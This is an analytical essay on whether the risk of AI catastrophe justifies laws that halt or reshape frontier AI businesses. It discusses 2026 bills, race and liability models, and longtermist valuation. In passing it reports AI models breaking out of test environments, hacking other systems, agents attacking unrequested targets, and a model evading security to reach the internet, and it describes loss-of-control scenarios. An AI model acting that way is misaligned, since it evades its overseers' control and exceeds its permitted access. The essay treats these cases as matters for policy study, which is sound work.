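# Using existential risk to justify overriding commercial business models: the argument and its limits

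## What is being claimed, and what would companies have to give up?

Some researchers, legislators and employees of artificial intelligence companies believe that advanced AI could kill very many people or end humanity's future. Many of them conclude that governments would be justified in stopping or changing activities that AI companies profit from, such as releasing a new model quickly or letting anyone download it. Most of their opponents accept that such a catastrophe would be terrible, but dispute other parts of the argument, such as how likely the catastrophe is or whether a government has the right to halt a product because of a forecast. In the second half of 2026 the argument moved into legislation, when members of the US Congress put forward three proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous AI model.

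An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or damage that societies cannot easily absorb, whether or not humanity survives. Legislators set the threshold much lower. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the three proposals, a risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Extinction would kill roughly 160 million times as many people. A legislator can therefore vote for such a bill without holding any view on extinction, and anyone who argues for it by citing extinction relies on a much stronger claim than the bill requires.

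The same definition lists three ways a model might do this harm. It might give someone help, unavailable from public sources, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Researchers who worry about extinction tend to start from loss of control. Developers shape a model through examples and feedback and cannot write its goals in directly, so it may pursue something they did not intend. If it were also better than people at planning and hacking, it could resist correction, and people might not get a second chance to fix the mistake. The worry grows if AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, because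 capabilities could then rise faster than anyone can test them.

There is evidence for the early steps of this story. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, pointed to AI models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in her office's 2026 release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The later steps, from a model that escapes a test to one that nobody can stop, rest on reasoning and extrapolation.

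### The practices at stake

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, including later modifications. The most familiar way to earn money from a frontier model is to sell access, by monthly subscription or by charging other businesses for each use. A company can charge the most while its model is the best on the market, and if it waits three months for more testing, it may lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

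A company that sells access to a model keeps the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests, slow the service or withdraw it. This makes some safety rules easy for the company to follow. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The operator of a hosted service can already do something close to this.

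An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, are public, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Companies release models this way to win users and outside developers, to undercut rivals' prices, or to sell hardware and services around a free product. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's machines, so a duty to keep a working off switch, read literally, is hard to reconcile with open-weight release. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which can require the developer to publish a new account of the model's risks.

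The third practice is the race to train stronger models, which is where most of the capital goes and what investors pay for. It is closely tied to the use of AI to automate AI research, in which models write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next model. Nobody buys automated research as a product, so a rule about what companies may release would not cover it. It has still become a main target of the newer proposals, partly because people in the industry asked for that. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with more than 1,300 signatories from leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response.

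### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument for overriding a business model goes like this:

1. The possible loss is vast.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Companies will not reduce that probability enough by themselves.
4. The proposed measure would reduce it.
5. The gain from the measure exceeds its cost, and no milder measure would do.
6. The body that acts has the right to act.

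Therefore the business model must yield to the measure.

Premises 4 to 6 are about a particular measure, so compulsory audits, licences and a moratorium each have a separate argument. A person can consistently accept the argument for audits and reject the one for a moratorium. The measures also differ in how much companies must give up. A company that must wait for approval loses speed but keeps its product, while a company that may not release weights at all gives up its way of doing business.

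It is tempting to go from premise 1 straight to the conclusion. A little notation shows what goes missing. Let L be the size of the loss, p₀ the probability of it without the measure, p₁ the probability with the measure, and C the measure's cost. The first half of premise 5 is then:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

A very large L makes the left side large only if p₀ and p₁ differ. Suppose a government stops one company from training a model, and a rival abroad trains an equally dangerous one a month later. If the danger ends up the same, p₀ equals p₁ and the left side is zero, however large L is. Premise 3 enters through p₀, which has to be the probability given the precautions companies would take anyway. An advocate who leaves out those precautions overstates how much the measure reduces the risk.

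The clause about milder measures requires comparing a strict measure with a milder alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, that compulsory audits would lower it to 1.2 percent, and that a moratorium would lower it to 1.1 percent. Audits alone would deliver 0.8 points of the moratorium's 0.9-point reduction, so a defender of the moratorium can use only the remaining 0.1 point to justify its extra burden.

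If L is big enough, even a tenth of a point may be worth a great deal. The size of the loss therefore lowers the standard that premises 2 and 5 have to meet, which critics who treat the stakes as mere rhetoric miss. But it cannot show that any given measure meets that standard, because someone still has to estimate p₀ and p₁. The inequality also leaves out premise 6. A private citizen who had done the sum correctly would still have no right to switch off a company's data centre, and an agency without a legal mandate is in much the same position.

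In practice, advocates do offer more than premise 1. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, for example, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He then added a separate reason to doubt the companies, namely that Congress had left social media firms to regulate themselves and had failed. That is a version of premise 3, and it could be wrong even if he is right about the threat. That September essay singled out independent monitors inside AI companies as a promising remedy. The bill he introduced in December goes further and requires approval before release. The threat was equally grave in both months, so its gravity cannot decide between monitors and licences.

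### A ladder of measures

Measures differ in how much of a company's own decision they take away. Disclosure rules take away the least. The company must publish its safety plans and report accidents, and may then sell what it likes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly this way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers traced the approach partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. State legislators afterwards emphasized transparency more and liability less. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that both state laws, like the July FRONTIER text, count only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, which excludes harm that accumulates over many small events. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act also belongs in this category. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal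 body that tests AI models, track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

The next measure is liability, which lets a company release a model but makes it pay if the model does harm. Its effect depends on details that drafters tend to leave open. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to the other duties in one developer's blueprint for regulation, but that it was also the hardest part to pin down because the blueprint states it only as a principle. A more basic difficulty is that liability could not be enforced after an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to sue.

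Testing and audit let outsiders into the company to check its models or safety procedures, but an unfavourable report does not stop anything unless an official has the power to act on it. Under all the measures described so far, then, the company still decides whether to release. These milder rules differ from what can be called overriding measures, which are public rules or orders that stop or reshape a profitable activity instead of only taxing it or requiring information about it. The distinction is not sharp, since a harsh enough liability rule can end a product as surely as a ban.

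Under pre-release approval, a company may not release a model until a public authority has agreed. This shifts the burden of proof away from the authority, which no longer has to show that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market. Delay costs the company money even when the model turns out to be harmless, and the length of the delay depends largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an approval requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows, and that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing.

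Emergency orders have no fixed place on the ladder. They are milder than requiring approval because they affect only a model that officials have found dangerous, but they are harsher on the company selling that model because they can withdraw a product that customers already depend on.

A pacing rule limits how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs that produce them, may grow. The most specific example is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that would take effect from 1 April 2027. The first caps the percentage of its computing power that a very large developer may spend on frontier research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents. The second bars the developer from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after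 the model's weights last changed, though the developer may still train it further, evaluate it, use it for safety and security work and sell it to customers. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They think it could meaningfully slow AI development. The bill would still let a developer sell subscriptions and paid access to a model, even while the developer is barred from using that model to help develop the next one.

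A moratorium stops an activity altogether for a time. California lawmakers say their December package includes "a temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence", according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has called for wider restrictions, including a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as Newsweek reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Moratoriums and pacing differ in degree, since capping an activity at zero stops it.

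The most extreme demand is public takeover. A 2025 Senate bill, which congress.wiki reproduces, would have officials draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", with a recommendation due to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The bill requires only planning, and no bill in Congress would immediately seize an AI company.

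The rungs are ordered for the typical company, and particular companies may rank them differently. A developer that gives away its model weights could probably accept a cap on research spending more easily than an approval rule. The reverse could well be true for a laboratory whose whole strategy depends on automated research.

### Three proposals before the US Congress

All three federal proposals go past the middle of the ladder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government would gain the power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who must show what before a model can be stopped. In the table below, the FRONTIER Act entry follows the July version, as explained in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan,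 2026). The other entries follow Hashim and colleagues, with the SAFE AI Act's emergency standard in the words of its sponsor, Jacobs.

| Proposal | Who may block | What, and on what finding | When the power starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The summary mentions no waiting period for emergency orders |
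| MONITOR Act | The federal government, through a licensing regime | Release of any covered model that lacks approval, with no finding of danger needed | Hashim and colleagues give no date |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce; CAISI for pacing | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency halts for "a serious and immediate danger"; growth beyond bounds that CAISI sets | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

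The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers all four of the practices above, because the Secretary could temporarily stop a company from training a model or using it internally. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only on a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime.

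The bill doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and for an emergency order it has to be present or impending. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure the size of the harm, so the Secretary has to judge premise 2. (Anthropic's own draft bill would use the same figures as a condition for blocking a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).) Premise 5 appears in the bill almost word for word. Government-licensed private verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

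The requirement to retain one of these verifiers would take effect late and apply only to the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The government has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the requirement takes effect a year after it licenses the first verifier able to do the work. If officials use all 180 days, that would be about a year and a half after enactment at the earliest. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Before the requirement takes effect, the Secretary could issue emergency orders but would have to learn of the danger in some other way, such as from the companies' own incident reports.

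Emergency powers are a poor fit for the argument from existential risk. An emergency order requires a finding that a particular model poses an imminent danger. But much of the fear about extinction is that each model will be a little more capable than the last, and that by the time one looks like an emergency, it may be able to evade whoever issues the order. Open weights raise a similar problem, because an order to the developer does not recall the copies. People who find this persuasive will want rules that apply before anyone can identify a dangerous model, and the other two proposals contain such rules.

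The MONITOR Act uses licensing, so companies need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this in effect turns the Trump administration's current approach into law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations for the checks.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or with customers, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The most novel clause, on pacing, would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated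 AI research. If they are right, the draft covers measures ranging from disclosure almost to a moratorium, and CAISI would choose how strict to be. A supporter of the bill therefore needs premises 4 and 5 to hold for whatever CAISI later decides, which is hard to establish in advance.

None of the three is law. The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since it first appeared. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the shorter bill on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*,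 2026). That version would still have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Trahan has since revised it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force and set no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. They have not formally introduced the bill. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors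 will almost certainly have to start again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that same month, most of its measures would begin only in the middle of 2028, more than a year after California's SB 27 would take effect.

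## Why might companies not limit the danger themselves?

Premise 3, that companies will not reduce the risk enough by themselves, does not depend on their being greedy. Decent and worried people could run a company and still release a model that the world would be better off without, because of who bears the losses or what their rivals are doing. The premise is also compatible with AI companies spending money on safety, as long as they stop too early.

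### Private profit and public risk

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity causing it, such as smoke from a factory. If a frontier model helped someone make a pathogen, most of the people killed would be neither customers nor shareholders of its developer. The developer's owners and staff would also be in danger, so they have more reason to be careful than a factory owner who doesn't breathe the smoke. But they would still collect nearly all of the profit while bearing a tiny part of the risk.

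*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the capacity to withstand AI failures as a public good. Everyone benefits when a company slows development or narrows a release, but that company bears the cost. Because speed and market share bring private returns, Mengesha concludes that companies will invest too little in this capacity.

The usual remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it does, which works as long as the company can pay. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $800 billion could earn $20 billion by releasing a model, and that the release carries a 0.5 percent chance of doing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only about $4 billion, so it would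 still profit on average by releasing the model.

- Society's expected loss is 0.005 × $20 trillion = $100 billion.
- The company's expected loss is at most 0.005 × $800 billion = $4 billion.

On average, the company gains $16 billion by releasing the model, while society as a whole, including the company, loses $80 billion. These figures leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and society would come out ahead if that exceeded $80 billion. The release is worthwhile for the company if the probability of catastrophe is below 2.5 percent, but for society only if it is below 0.1 percent. Between those probabilities, a company that follows its financial interest will release a model that does more harm than good on average.

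Halving the probability of the catastrophe would reduce society's expected loss by $50 billion but the company's by only $2 billion, so the company has no financial reason to spend $3 billion on a safety measure that would do this. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written widely on AI liability, pointed out in Noema magazine that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. If the catastrophe in the example cost $40 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be $4 billion.

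Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it caused. An $800 billion company could pay in full for most accidents, including one that did $1 billion of damage, the amount that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. Limited liability therefore gives it little reason to neglect a disaster of that size, and the argument is about much larger ones.

### Racing, and misjudging the danger

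Competition can make a company take fewer precautions even if it would suffer the disaster itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a small game-theoretic model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

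A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, a team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when gain and price balance, at

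s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Let μ be 1. Two teams with maximum enmity each settle on s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and with five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60 percent risk. All of them value a disaster at zero, the worst outcome in the model, and they cut safety anyway.

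Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. With two fully hostile teams, the chance rises from one half to two thirds when the teams know their own and each other's capabilities. Requiring companies to publish the capabilities of their unreleased models might therefore speed up the race. Requiring them to publish safety plans should not have that effect.

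These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with one winner, in which more safety always means less speed. Today's AI companies sell competing products, and second place is worth a great deal of money. The model fits better if a company believes that whoever first automates AI research will gain a permanent lead. Some people at the companies seem to believe something like this.

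In the other well-known model there is no rivalry at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined several agents who care only about the common good and who can each take some step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

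P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1, acting if the estimate is positive. A single agent will wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half, and with ten it is 82 percent. The one who acts is the one who most underestimates the danger. Open-weight release fits this description closely, because a single developer can release a model and nobody can take the weights back.

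The unilateralist's curse is weaker if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so ten companies probably don't make ten independent judgments. Companies could also correct for the curse without a regulator if each demanded a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent in a group of four should act only if it estimates the benefit at above 1, while an agent on its own could act on any estimate above 0. This correction requires each company to trust the others to hold back too. If every agent has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, so an approval system with many vetoes would err toward blocking good projects.

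### What the companies did in 2026

People inside the companies describe much the same pressure. The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement, though it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

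In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic immediately committed to one step, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei left common limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies. He called some of this coordination legally challenging without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Insiders know these pressures at first hand, but Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

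Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The announcement came eleven days after a stock market debut that followed an $81 billion share sale (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved,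 and was moving more than 100 people from other work into safety and security. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

So AI companies do sometimes give up commercial advantage for safety. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

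That estimate counts lost time but leaves out any added safety. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far larger than three days of delay would suggest. However, outsiders can't easily check whether it does. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between two models.

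The waiting periods in the November essay are further evidence about premise 3. Amodei proposed that the law should stop every company from using a newly trained frontier model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. For Anthropic alone he adopted 14 days, as an experiment that might be extended. The difference is a rough measure of how far a company that wants to slow down will go without its rivals. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland estimates that 14 days, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer period would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock,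 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, but it also used the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent confirmation. All these delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley explained why a careful company might keep going. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it leads the race and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely by its own estimate. This is a more defensible form of the enmity in the race model, since it comes from distrust of the rivals' judgment. Every company can reason this way about the others, but they can't all be right that the outcome would be better if they led.

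### Customers and reputation

The best argument against premise 3 is that customers want safe products. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to do what it is told, and a model that breaks out of its test environment is bad publicity for its developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, so it is hard to know how strong the effect is.

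Reputation may help more than the $800 billion example suggests. An accident that did $1 billion of damage might reduce a company's market value by $50 billion, and a company that foresees this will take precautions worth far more than its legal bill. But reputation is part of what the company is worth, so losing it cannot push the total loss above $800 billion. Customers also pay mainly for safety that they can observe and that protects them. The bank cares whether the agent moves its money correctly, but has less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. The bank may also never learn what an unreleased model did inside the laboratory.

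Amodei doesn't claim that a race to the top on safety is enough. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company trying to lead on safety by staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals are being drawn into both races at once, which isn't worth it if the safety standards at the top are still far too low.

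### Making companies pay in advance

In theory, liability and insurance could correct companies' incentives while leaving every release decision to them. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mostly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that current US law falls short because victims must prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. He would make developers strictly liable, so that victims need not prove negligence. Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault, and says that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

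Strict liability does not change the $800 billion ceiling. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" the liability that courts could never collect after a catastrophe. When a company causes an accident that it can pay for but that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse outcome. Weil writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

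In the earlier example, the company faces $4 billion of a $100 billion expected loss. If the release also carries a 20 percent chance of a near miss, a court would have to award $480 billion for each near miss to make the company face the other $96 billion. An award of just over $80 billion would be enough to make this release unprofitable. But if the chance of a near miss is below 12 percent, the full award exceeds what the company is worth, and the company is judgment-proof again.

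Trout (2024) raises four objections to such awards in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Accidents that reliably point to a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection inconsistently, and companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering. Weil conceded in a post for LawAI that liability works poorly for huge risks that give no warning, and that it cannot sensibly charge a company for making its rivals hurry. He also agreed, in a discussion of his proposal, that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. A model that behaved well until it could escape would produce no near miss to sue over.

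The most frequently cited precedent is nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies did not want to build reactors without that coverage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and had the government indemnify operators beyond their private insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a similar system for frontier AI, in which the developer alone is liable, up to a cap, even if no one proves it was at fault. He answers the worry that a cap encourages recklessness by noting that bankruptcy already limits what anyone can pay.

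That is right if the cap is close to what the company is worth, but a lower cap weakens the incentive. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), treats about $20 billion as a liability that insurers could feasibly cover most or all of. If the law capped liability there, the company's expected loss in the example would fall from $4 billion to $100 million. An insurer might still demand good safety practices before selling cover, but only to protect its own $20 billion. Price-Anderson was meant to get reactors built as well as to compensate victims, so it is an odd model for a law meant to reduce dangerous releases. Its fees also did little to reward care, because the government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, and operators could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant.

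For risks that no private insurer could cover, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This makes honesty the best strategy if most of the others are honest. Developers would want to understate the danger to keep their fees down, so one option is to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Part of the money would fund safety research.

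The developer pays the fee before anything goes wrong, so the scheme does not depend on anyone surviving to sue. The insurance half still fails in an existential catastrophe, and Trout notes that governments too are judgment-proof against risks of that kind. Without the insurance, the fee is in effect a tax on danger. In the example, the fee would be about $100 billion on a release that earns $20 billion, so the company would cancel the release, as it would under a ban. Unlike a ban, the fee would let the company release the model profitably if it cut the risk to 0.05 percent, because the fee would then drop to $10 billion. But the scheme depends on an accurate risk estimate. If the survey put the risk at 0.05 percent when it was really 0.5 percent, the company would pay $10 billion and release the model.

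## Are the stakes large enough to outweigh the costs?

Premise 5 requires a measure's expected gain, (p₀ − p₁) × L, to exceed its cost, C. To compare the two, a government must first decide whose lives count, then express the loss L in the same units as the cost, usually money. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live, while US agencies that assess safety rules mainly count people living now or in the near future. The agencies' approach gives a far smaller L, but it is still large enough to justify substantial costs.

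### Counting everyone who might ever live

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a central moral priority. Its defenders include the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Their best-known argument has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better than one with fewer. On this view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, because it would also prevent all those future lives.

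Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trillion more people will live if humanity survives. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, the measure would be worth $1 quadrillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this reasoning "overshoots". It supports doing more about catastrophes, which they favour, but it also supports extreme sacrifices by people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Very cautious regulation of technology would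 also deprive people of new products and cures. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also see moral objections to imposing it, but think its political infeasibility is reason enough for longtermists to ask for something else.

An L this large also makes it too easy to justify the strictest measure available. In the earlier example, a moratorium cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points more than audits did. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, even that difference outweighs any burden a moratorium could place on companies or their customers.

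Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is one of the main longtermist works, rejected the charge of overshooting in an online exchange. He argued that people can matter equally whenever they live, just as they can wherever they were born, without present people owing vast sacrifices to future ones. On his view, a longtermist can accept limits on what anyone may force others to give up, and can allow for moral uncertainty and respect for other people's values. Ord added that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad for other reasons, such as that it would break a partnership going back 10,000 generations. He also doubted that any serious longtermist proposal goes too far. He himself proposed that the world spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and perhaps 1 percent of world output in the long run.

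The reply to Ord was that the chapter criticised only the best-known longtermist argument, and that others may well avoid overshooting. But a government cannot use those other arguments to decide where to stop, because they do not settle how much a measure must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs. Ord had also likened his target to the $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley propose, which he put at 2 percent of a year's US GDP. The programme would spread that money over a decade, so it comes to about 0.2 percent a year.

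Ord is probably right that longtermists can avoid extreme conclusions. But a longtermist who accepts limits on what the state may force people to give up cannot argue from the size of the future alone that a company must stop. The argument then also depends on where those limits lie, which the number of future people does not determine.

### Counting people alive today

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money a government assigns to preventing one expected death. Officials derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

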